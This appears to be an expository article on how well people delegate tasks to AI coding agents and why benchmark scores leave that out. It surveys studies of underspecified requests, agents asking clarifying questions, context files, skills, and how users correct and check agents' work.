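# The quality of human delegation in evaluations of human-AI teams

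## What an agent's score leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Researchers and developers measure agents by giving them a set of tasks and counting how many they complete. In ordinary use, someone has to give the agent its task, and people vary widely in how carefully and skillfully they do this. Delegation quality is how well a person chooses, specifies, informs, steers and checks the work they give to an agent. It affects the result, but most evaluations either hold the person's contribution constant or don't record it.

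Suppose two programmers ask the same agent to fix a function in their shared code that crashes when it receives an empty list of orders. The first writes only that the function crashes on empty input and that the agent should fix it. The second also writes that the function should return a total of zero. Given the first request, the agent might reasonably return zero, return nothing, or stop the program with a clearer error message, but only returning zero suits the monthly sales report that relies on the function. If the agent picks another repair, the first programmer will think it less capable than the second does. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in *RealSWE*. Adding the desired behaviour to a bare bug report raised the share of bugs that agents fixed by about 8 percentage points, averaged over four models.

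The principal is the person or organisation that gives the task and on whose behalf the agent acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word "user" for whoever issues the initial request, including other AI agents. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An evaluation gives an AI system an input and grades the output. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests with a common scoring method, which lets different developers compare results. SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, gives the agent a problem report from an open-source software project along with the project's code, then runs the project's tests on the agent's repair.

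Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to automated tests that run without real users, defines eight components of an evaluation, including the task, the trial and the grader, but the person who gives the task is not one of them. It adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

### Five acts of delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Google DeepMind, February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero describe delegation as a sequence of decisions about who receives a task, with what authority and responsibility, under which specifications and with what intent. The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, and much of it concerns future networks of agents that hire one another. The framework's elements also apply to one person working with one agent, where they amount to five acts.

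The principal first decides what to delegate, if anything. For a small, routine job, explaining the task and verifying the result can take more effort than the work is worth. The principal may also delegate only part of a job. In an example from Feng and colleagues, someone studying the economic effects of generative AI has the agent read and summarise reports, but handles the hypotheses and data analysis themselves.

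The specification is the part of a request that describes the result the principal wants and what counts as done. In the crashing function example, it is the sentence about returning zero. The principal separately supplies context, which consists of facts that bear on the work but do not describe the result, such as that the sales report depends on this function or that a colleague is rewriting the neighbouring file. Good context can make up for a specification that lacks detail, since an agent that has been told about the report may work out that an error message would be the wrong repair.

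Steering covers the corrections, answers and new directions that the principal gives while the agent works. The product partly determines how much steering is possible. Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles for the user, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that developers can set the user's role separately from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may still consult its user before every action.

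Finally, the principal checks the work and decides whether to accept it. Automated tests can settle some results, while others need an expert's judgement. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the principal keep dividing a task until somebody can verify the result of each part, which means planning for checking from the start. Checking is also hard to do well. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect, and the failures users rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice.

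Doing one part of delegation well can make up for doing another badly. A person who writes a vague request but reads every changed line may end up with the same working function as someone who writes a precise request and only glances at the result, though the two may spend different amounts of time. It is therefore hard to tell from the final result alone which part went well.

### Success as a function of four things

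Write S(model, harness, task, principal) for the probability that a given model, in a given harness, completes a given task for a given principal. It is a probability because the same arrangement can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators estimate it from repeated trials. A usual benchmark then reports:

Score(model, harness) = average over tasks of S(model, harness, task, p₀)

Here p₀ is the principal that the designers built into the benchmark. This principal has already chosen the task, sends one prepared description, usually answers no questions, and checks the result with tests the agent cannot see. When a benchmark requires conversation, a second language model, called a simulated user, often plays the person.

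Evaluators have good reasons for fixing p₀. Anthropic advises that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Its example is a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. An agent can fail such a task through no fault of its own, and the ambiguity adds noise to every comparison between models. But removing the ambiguity means that the score describes an agent working for someone who never leaves out anything that matters to the grader. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Position* about SWE-bench, whose tasks all start from a clearly filed report.

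What a group of real users would experience is a different average, taken over principals as well as tasks:

Score in use = average over tasks and principals of S(model, harness, task, principal)

A benchmark with careful task descriptions can rank models incorrectly when some models depend more than others on the quality of the request. In a hypothetical example, model A completes 70% of tasks for careful principals and 50% for terse ones, while model B completes 64% and 58%. The benchmark puts A ahead by six points, but B leads by 61% to 60% for a population divided equally between careful and terse principals. If weaker delegation lowered every model's success by the same amount, the benchmark would overstate performance but still rank the models correctly.

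The principal is a hidden variable in the sense that this factor varies in use, but benchmarks hold it constant and studies of real use may not record it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) points out that a run can count as complete even if the user had to supervise it closely or undo some of its effects.

Researchers have begun to split scores into their sources, so far without a term for the principal. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, divides the variation in benchmark scores among the model, the harness, the interaction between the two, and repeated runs. In symbols, the score of a single run is

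y = μ + α(model) + β(harness) + γ(model, harness) + ε

where μ is the overall mean and ε is the deviation of that run. If every run uses the same principal, the principal's influence does not drop out of the equation. Whatever a clear request adds for all models raises μ. Whatever it adds for one model beyond the others goes into α, where it looks like a property of the model.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a trial of three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Coding benchmarks generally give each task a single description, so this kind of analysis can't distinguish a badly described task from a difficult one. Part of the 32% may therefore reflect how well somebody wrote the request.

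A factor can affect scores considerably and still explain only a small share of the variance, because single pass-or-fail outcomes are very noisy. At a success rate of one half, the 2.7% share for models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points between their scores, and the 0.3% share for harnesses corresponds to just under 3 points. By the same arithmetic, an 8-point gap between two kinds of request, each used in half the runs, would explain only about 0.6% of the variance.

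### Wording, unaided skill and the harness

Two requests differ only in wording if they allow exactly the same results, and they differ in information if one allows a result that the other rules out. "The function fails on an empty list, please correct this" and "crashes on empty list, fix it" differ only in wording, but adding "it should return zero" to either one adds information. An underspecified request omits information needed to tell the intended result from other plausible ones.

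The distinction matters because delegation quality would be little more than luck with wording if phrasing caused most of the differences between principals. Language models have a reputation for reacting to trivial changes of phrasing, but the evidence mostly suggests that phrasing is not the main cause. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten variants of minimal prompts with ten variants of prompts that stated the task and the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2–3% across the fuller ones. These results suggest that much of the variation earlier work attributed to wording was due to missing information. However, the models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and fuller instructions lowered accuracy on one set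 of news articles.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) finds that grading is another cause of apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. Across seven models and twelve prompt templates, much of that sensitivity came from scoring methods that missed correct answers phrased in unexpected ways, and it shrank when a language model judged the answers instead. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect on coding agents when they rewrote requests in a casual style but kept the content.

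Delegating a task is also a different skill from doing it. An accountant who cannot program may know exactly what total a customer without orders should have, while a programmer who could repair the function in five minutes may leave that detail out because it seems obvious. Tomašev and colleagues describe this problem in human organisations, where experienced people misjudge what a junior colleague knows and give underspecified requests. Expertise probably helps more with checking the result, since the principal has to recognise a wrong answer. Some researchers separate the two skills by using the term "collaborative ability" for a person's estimated skill at solving problems with an AI, as distinct from solving them alone.

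The quality of the harness can look like the quality of the principal, because both can change the model's score. Gorinova and colleagues list nine harnesses in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when only the harness changed. Teams with unequal budgets built these harnesses, so the figures do not show which component made the difference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a more tightly controlled trial in which the choice of harness barely affected success, although one model used twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solved task in one harness as in another.

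Unlike delegation, a harness stays the same when the principal changes. The distinction is less clear for standing instructions, such as a file that sets out a project's coding conventions. The file is part of the harness if it ships with the product, but it is context supplied in advance if the principal wrote it. A harness may also take over some of the principal's work. One that prompts the agent to ask what the function should return would help the first programmer much more than the second, so differences between principals should be smaller in some harnesses than in others.

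### Requests as incomplete contracts

The word "principal" comes from the economics of contracts. In the standard problem, an employer (the principal) hires an employee (the agent) whose interests may differ from the employer's and whose effort the employer cannot fully observe. Much of the theory is about how pay should depend on performance under these conditions. The parties also often cannot set out detailed terms in advance. The Nobel Prize's background essay *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* credits Oliver Hart and his collaborators with the main insight into this problem, which is that a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do in every situation must instead specify who has the right to decide.

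*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied this line of thought to AI. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is costly, and some conditions are impossible to describe or verify. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200, for example, leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The paper is about the reward function that a designer gives an AI system, but the same limits apply to a principal typing a request. Mittal and colleagues think instructions such as "fix a piece of code" unavoidably leave the agent considerable discretion.

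On this view, leaving details out of a request can be sensible. Parties sometimes write an incomplete contract on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. A principal who sends a short request and stands ready to answer questions does much the same. The length or completeness of the first message is therefore not a measure of delegation quality. A benchmark that sends one message and then grades the outcome doesn't count the guidance such a principal planned to give later.

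Contracts also work because custom and law fill their gaps. A buyer doesn't have to write that the peas must not be rotten. An agent fills gaps from its training and the material it is working with. If every neighbouring function returns zero for an empty list, the first programmer's bare request may be enough. So whether a request is adequate depends on the model that receives it, which is one reason S may not separate neatly into a part for the model and a part for the principal.

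The parallel is weakest on conflicts of interest. Economists model employees as people with their own aims, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that an AI agent in principle shares the goal its designer sets. They add that a conflict can still arise when the stated reward differs from what people want. An incomplete request can do damage without such a conflict, since an agent that fully shares the user's goal can still choose the error message if it has no information about the monthly sales report.

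## What the written request contributes

To measure how much the request matters, researchers keep the task, model and harness the same and change only the text the agent receives. Most of these experiments use programming tasks because open-source projects have thousands of past requests on record, along with tests for grading a new attempt at each one.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

On the code-sharing website GitHub, programmers report bugs and request features by filing "issues". A developer who resolves an issue submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) and often adds tests of the new behaviour. SWE-bench pairs 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects with the patches that resolved them. For each pair, the evaluators restore the project's code to its state before the fix and have the agent write its own patch.

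*UTBoost* (2025), a paper on the rigour of this grading, describes two kinds of test. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's own fix is applied, so they show whether the agent solved the problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass on both versions, so they show whether the agent broke anything else. An attempt succeeds only if it passes both kinds.

The developer's fix therefore determines which result counts as correct. If the maintainers of the crashing function had made it return zero, a test would probably check for zero. An agent that produced a clear error message would fail, even though the report "crashes on empty input" permits either repair. OpenAI tried to remove such cases by having 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, and kept 500 with clear issues and suitable tests as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 harder tasks, adds to each issue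 a list of requirements describing the behaviour the tests check. These changes make the grading fairer, but they also give the agent a more carefully specified request than it would usually receive.

### Ordinary requests for the same tasks

RealSWE, which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, measures how far these benchmark descriptions differ from what people write, and how much the difference hurts performance. It first lists the kinds of information a request can contain. A request to fix a bug may include the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the failure, details of the computing environment, and additional information such as links and dates. A feature request may include the feature, the motivation for it, and additional information.

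They then took the first message of each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. Of these messages, 1,589 asked for new code or a bug fix. The researchers discarded 871, mostly because an agent or another tool had produced the text, which left 718 written by people. A language model labelled the information in these messages and in 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and human annotators checked samples of the labels.

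Bare requests, which state only the problem or feature, with or without additional information, made up 88% of the real prompts and 7% of the benchmark problems. Bare requests can be long, presumably because a pasted error message counts as part of the problem. The real prompts averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four coding benchmarks. The real prompts differed most from the benchmark problems in how often they stated the desired behaviour and the motivation, which real users seldom did.

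| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark problems that include it | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | +8.0 points |
| Bug fixes: reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% | No consistent benefit |
| Bug fixes: environment details | 3.3% | 25.9% | No consistent benefit |
| Bug fixes: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% | No consistent benefit |
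| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | +3.4 points, less certain |
| Features: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% | No consistent benefit |

To measure these effects, Kim and colleagues produced several versions of each benchmark task. A language model sorted the sentences of the original description into the categories, then rephrased them in the casual, imperative style of the real prompts. This required a description that covered every category. For 101 bug reports that lacked only the environment details, the researchers filled those in from the test machine's settings. After quality checks they had 381 task families, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The versions in a family have different requests but the same code, correct fix and tests.

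The main comparison used one bare version from each family. About three quarters of these contained only the problem or feature, and the rest included other information, as in SWE-chat. In each of three runs, seven models attempted every task once with the original description and once with the bare one, all in the same simple harness.

| Model | Original description | Bare request | Change | Change on bug fixes | Change on features |
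|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

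All seven models scored lower with bare requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and by 6.4 on average. Each lost between 10% and 16% of its original score. Six also cost slightly more to run, which suggests that the agents did some extra searching to make up for the missing information.

The order of the models also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only one percentage point had separated these three on the original descriptions. The best model and the two worst kept their places. Kim and colleagues found a significant change in the gap between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus (p = 0.04). However, this is one selected pair out of 21, so the evidence for a change in ranking is much weaker than the evidence for a general fall.

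### What a request needs to contain

Kim and colleagues next removed one category of information at a time, using the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models. For bug fixes, they dropped the additional information, then the environment details, then the reproduction steps, leaving only the problem and the desired behaviour. Success fell by only 1.8 points on average over all three steps, and one model improved significantly when the environment details were removed. Removing the desired behaviour then lowered success by another 7.1 to 8.9 points, depending on the model.

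Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered success by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, while the other three models lost 1.8 to 2.8 points each, which could be due to chance. The average drop was also not statistically significant on one of the two tests. Kim and colleagues suggest that motivation matters less here because a feature request already describes the behaviour the person wants. For example, someone who asks for an option to skip a program's start-up checks has already said what the option should do. Adding that the checks slow down every restart would mainly help with the details.

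A likely reason for the whole pattern is that an agent can discover only some facts for itself. It can reproduce a crash by running the code and look up the machine's software versions, but neither step reveals what the function must return for the monthly sales report. Tone doesn't convey that either, which may be why a casual style made no significant difference.

The figure for desired behaviour may overstate what an ordinary user's description contributes. For tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Kim and colleagues merged the benchmark's list of requirements into the description before sorting it. Some of that text presumably counted as desired behaviour, and it was written to match the tests. A user's single sentence about the intended result would usually be less exact. The seven models also did not include the strongest coding models available at the time, which may be better at working out what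 a user intended.

*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, makes benchmark requests realistic in another way, by rewriting existing tasks to follow patterns found in real exchanges between developers and agents. As Kim and colleagues point out, each rewrite changes several properties of the request at once, so nobody can tell how much each one contributes to a change in score. If a rewrite drops the desired behaviour and the reproduction steps and also makes the tone casual, the change in score reflects all three edits. The size of this combined effect depends on how much each rewrite removes and whose messages served as the pattern, so estimates from the two papers can differ without either being wrong. The combined estimate is useful for judging how far a benchmark overstates performance for a particular group of users, but those users can't learn from it which sentence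 to add to their requests.

### Asking for what is missing

An agent that isn't told the desired behaviour could ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do so and how much it helps. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, telling it to convey the general problem but leave out so much that a coding agent could not solve it. The summaries lost most of the error messages and code excerpts, and kept on average about 18% of the original words. The researchers found that the summaries contained less technical detail than real issues that reviewers had judged underspecified. RealSWE also removes less than *Ambig-SWE*, leaving the problem statement and any error message in it intact.

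Six models worked under three conditions. In the "hidden" condition, the agent received only the summary. In the "interaction" condition, it received the summary and could question a simulated user that had the full issue. In the "full" condition, it received the original issue and hints from the developers' discussion, which an ordinary SWE-bench run does not supply. The simulated user also had these hints and knew which files needed changing.

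Without explicit encouragement, the models almost never asked questions. In a separate test, each model received either a full issue or a summary at random. Its response counted as correct if it asked questions about a summary or asked none about a full issue, so a model that never asks scores 50%.

Claude Sonnet 4 reached 74% when the instructions permitted questions and 89% when they stressed that success depended on asking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement, reaching 84%. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any of the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything under the strongest encouragement, including 93% of the complete issues. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so these detection rates may not describe current agents.

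In the main experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by telling the agent that details were missing and requiring it to ask. Every model then solved significantly more tasks than in the hidden condition and significantly fewer than in the full-information condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

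The paper's best-known figure, an improvement of "up to 74%", is relative to performance in the hidden condition. It is not a gain of 74 percentage points or the share of lost performance that questions recovered. If a model solves 20% of tasks from the summaries and 45% from the full issues, a 74% improvement would raise its rate to about 35%. The model would then reach 77% of its full-information rate but recover only 59% of the performance it had lost. The paper describes the result for the Claude 3.5 models as two different quantities, 80% of full performance in one place and 80% of the gap in another.

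The content of the questions mattered too. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about behaviour they could not determine from it. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but both gained nearly the same amount of new information by the researchers' measure. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user would be unlikely to know.

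Some models also asked which files to change, although they could have found this out themselves. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of tasks when it obtained this information and 5% when it did not. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 67% and 61%, and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the information. The models chose when to ask, so these gaps may partly reflect differences between tasks. Still, they fit the idea that as agents get better at searching code, a request needs to include less of what the code already shows.

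Questions are therefore a promising remedy if the agent asks few of them and chooses them well. Kim and colleagues recommend that coding products ask users specifically for the desired behaviour or motivation before starting work. However, asking did not make the agents more efficient. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps with questions and 65 without, and these counts exclude the time the user would spend answering.

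### Shortened prompts in office work

Experiments of this kind are rarer outside programming. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and retail managers. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Its prompts are unusually thorough. Expert graders considered 89% of them well specified and 8% underspecified.

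In one experiment, the researchers shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. They cut explanations of where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. GPT-5 then did worse in the expert comparisons, and the researchers report that it struggled in particular to work out the context. This result points in the same direction as the coding results, but the experiment is coarser because it removes several kinds of information together. It also tests only GPT-5, and its win rates are not comparable with the benchmark's main scores because it uses an earlier version of the task set. The researchers report no results for professionals working from the shortened prompts, who might have struggled as well.

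GPT-5 could in principle have worked out for itself where to find data in an attached file, much as a coding agent can find the right file. GPT-5's difficulty doing so suggests that how much a principal must supply, rather than leave the agent to find, depends on the model and the kind of work.

Patwardhan and colleagues also improved GPT-5's results with a long instruction to convert its documents to images, inspect them for errors and check them against the request. The instruction contained nothing about any particular task, yet it raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. Before the change, over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and afterwards none did. A principal can evidently help by describing how to work, as well as what to produce.

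### When extra context helps

Even if missing information lowers success, adding more may not always raise it. Developers often give an agent more information through a standing instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes a project's layout, conventions and tools. The agent reads this file at the start of every session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such files in popular projects, reports that controlled studies have found mixed effects on success and cost.

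The most extensive experiment here is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which tested four coding agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. On the new tasks, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, while files generated by a language model lowered it by 2 points. Chance could explain either change, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also raised the cost by 23%.

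The files did affect how the agents worked. When a file mentioned the Python tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the added cost. But the project overviews common in these files did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the project's other documentation lacks, such as unusual conventions.

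Two features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes. The researchers found many of the original issues in the smaller projects too vague to test, so they had a language model write a detailed description of each task, with sections on expected behaviour and specification. An instruction file has less to add to such a description than to a bare request. The tests also check only whether the code works, so a file that makes an agent follow the team's naming conventions may save the developer time without changing the score.

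Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects and also found no measurable effect on success. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. By Khatri's simulation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. The inspection of individual failures is more informative, and it showed that agents that came close to passing usually lacked engineering skill rather than some fact about the project. When one file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, although this comparison covers only five tasks.

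The benefits are larger when the added text contains expertise that the model lacks. A "skill" is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and examples, which an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-selected skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already have much of the knowledge a skill could provide. Sets of at most three modules worked better than larger ones. When agents had to write their own skills before starting, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills, partly because some of what they wrote was wrong but stated with confidence.

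The average gain probably overstates how much skills help with typical work, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Skills can also lower success. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) reports that the effects of individual programming skills ranged from a gain of 17.7 points to a loss of 17.0. The losses came from skills whose templates led the agent to disregard explicit instructions in the task. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, describes a similar pattern in an earlier version of SkillsBench. Skills lowered success on 16 of 84 tasks, by 39.3 points in the worst case, where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting guidance.

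*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) found little evidence that knowing a developer's preferences, which are not in the code, helps a coding agent. Huang, Du and Lan extracted preferences from 13 developers' past sessions in SWE-chat and turned them into personal skills. They then replayed other sessions with a simulated developer, and a language model scored the results out of 100. A personal skill made a significant difference in only one of eight comparisons across different models. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if the skills did nothing.

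In a further comparison, agents scored 65.3 without a skill, 67.6 with the developer's own skill, 67.8 with that of another developer chosen at random, and 68.4 with a generic skill drawn from all the developers. Only the generic skill was significantly better than none. Personal skills raised scores by about 10 points when the developer had at least six past sessions related to the new task, but that figure is based on 12 tasks. Preferences about working style may also matter to the developer more than they affect the task-completion score.

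Extra context helps when it gives the agent relevant information that the agent lacks and cannot easily find. Context that repeats what the code already shows mostly adds cost, and context that conflicts with the request can make the result worse.

### Rewritten prompts in place of people

All these experiments alter text to represent differences between principals, but people do not omit information the way an experimenter does. A developer may leave out the desired behaviour when neighbouring functions make it obvious and state it when several repairs seem plausible. RealSWE includes only bug reports that originally stated the desired behaviour, and removes it from all of them. If developers are good at judging when they need to say what they want, the average fall of 9.1 points on bug fixes overstates the effect of what they leave out in practice. Kim and colleagues suspect that people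 often don't realise how useful the information is, or haven't yet decided what they want, in which case the fall would be more realistic.

People can also reply, so a request that fails in a single-message experiment may require only one more exchange in real use, plus the time it takes the user to notice the mistake. The 718 real prompts are only the opening messages of their sessions, and some developers may have described the desired behaviour later.

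Simulated users may err in the opposite direction. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE is given the complete issue and answers every question that the issue covers. A real user might be away from the keyboard, misunderstand the question or not know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be less cooperative.

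## What the person contributes while the work is under way

A principal also contributes after making the request. When the agent returns its work, the principal looks at it, or at a summary of it. A principal who notices a problem can send a correction, which starts another round, or give up. A principal who misses the problem accepts the work as it stands. If the first programmer reads that the crashing function now stops with an error message, the bare request leads to one more exchange, but otherwise the monthly sales report breaks.

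A simple model shows how much these reactions can matter. Suppose each of the agent's attempts is right with probability a, the principal notices a wrong attempt with probability n, and a principal who has noticed asks for another attempt with probability c. If the principal always accepts a right attempt, then

Success = a / (1 − (1 − a) × n × c)

because each correction puts the principal back where they began. Take an attentive, persistent person for whom n and c are both 0.9, and a less careful one for whom both are 0.5. With an agent that is right half the time, the first succeeds in 84% of cases and the second in 57%. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the figures are 99% and 96%. Differences between people should therefore shrink as agents get better at a given kind of task, and open up again when the same people move on to harder tasks. The model leaves out that a well-informed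 correction makes the next attempt more likely to be right, which would widen the gap.

With the weaker agent, the less careful person accepts a wrong result 29% of the time and gives up 14% of the time. A session log would show that they gave up, but an error they never noticed would look like a success.

### How developers correct coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the collection from which Kim and colleagues took their real prompts, also records what happened after the first message. The paper analyses almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had chosen to log their work. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

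Pushback includes rejections, reports that something is broken, and corrections in which the user supplies missing information, so it doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. Some of the 46% therefore comes from users adding information that their original request lacked. Users also seem to step in when a correction is easy to make. Finishing a plan, just before starting work, accounted for 0.1% of the agent's actions overall but 14.7% of its last actions before an interruption.

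A language model sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour. "Expert nitpickers" keep a stable goal and correct the details, "vague requesters" leave the decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" alter the goal partway through. All of them differ from a benchmark user who sends one complete message and never replies. Expert nitpicking was the most common pattern, even in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. It accounted for 37% of those sessions. Mind changers made up 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of the others. The labels describe sessions, so the same developer can be a nitpicker on a familiar project and a vague requester on a new one.

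Users who often correct an agent do not necessarily check its work carefully. Users pushed back about equally often in vibe coding and in other sessions, yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, against 0.15 where the developer and agent wrote the code together and 0.12 where the developer wrote it all. People may correct what they can see, such as a misplaced button, but miss security weaknesses because the program still looks finished. That would fit the survey by Mittal and colleagues, whose respondents considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. The three groups of sessions may also have involved different kinds of code.

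SWE-chat includes a session only if the developer commits some work, so it may leave out many sessions in which the developer gave up and discarded everything. Baumann and colleagues rated the success of the recorded sessions from 0 to 100 and found an average of 73. They calculate that the average would have been 59 if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero. The developers were also early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project.

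### Expertise and success in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people, about 235,000 across some 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

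Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. It was specific to the task, so an accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they knew exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and caught the case it got wrong.

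Anthropic had a model read the whole transcript and rate the user's outcome as success, partial success or failure, because it could not ask users whether they got what they wanted. "Verified success" required a success rating plus at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to the project) or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as troubled if it contained solid evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, and as abandoned if it was also rated a failure and produced no code.

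| Outcome | Novices | Higher levels of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (all levels above novice) |

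Intermediate users do nearly as well as experts, so most of the benefit of expertise comes from having a working grasp of the task. Both groups reach verified success about twice as often as novices, but they reach at least partial success only about 1.2 times as often. The two gaps are similar in percentage points.

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers scored slightly above it. Managers may direct agents well, but they may also be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success. Non-programmers who choose to use a coding agent are probably more technically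 confident than their colleagues.

### Two ratings from one transcript

Anthropic's ratings of expertise and success are not independent, because models derived both from the same text. One sign of expertise is what the user asks Claude to verify, and one sign of verified success is a passing set of tests. A user who tells Claude to run the tests is therefore likely to score higher on both, even if the code is no better. This overlap can't explain the whole pattern, since novices also did worse on partial success, which does not require hard evidence. But a model may still rate the user's earlier instructions more favourably because the session ended well.

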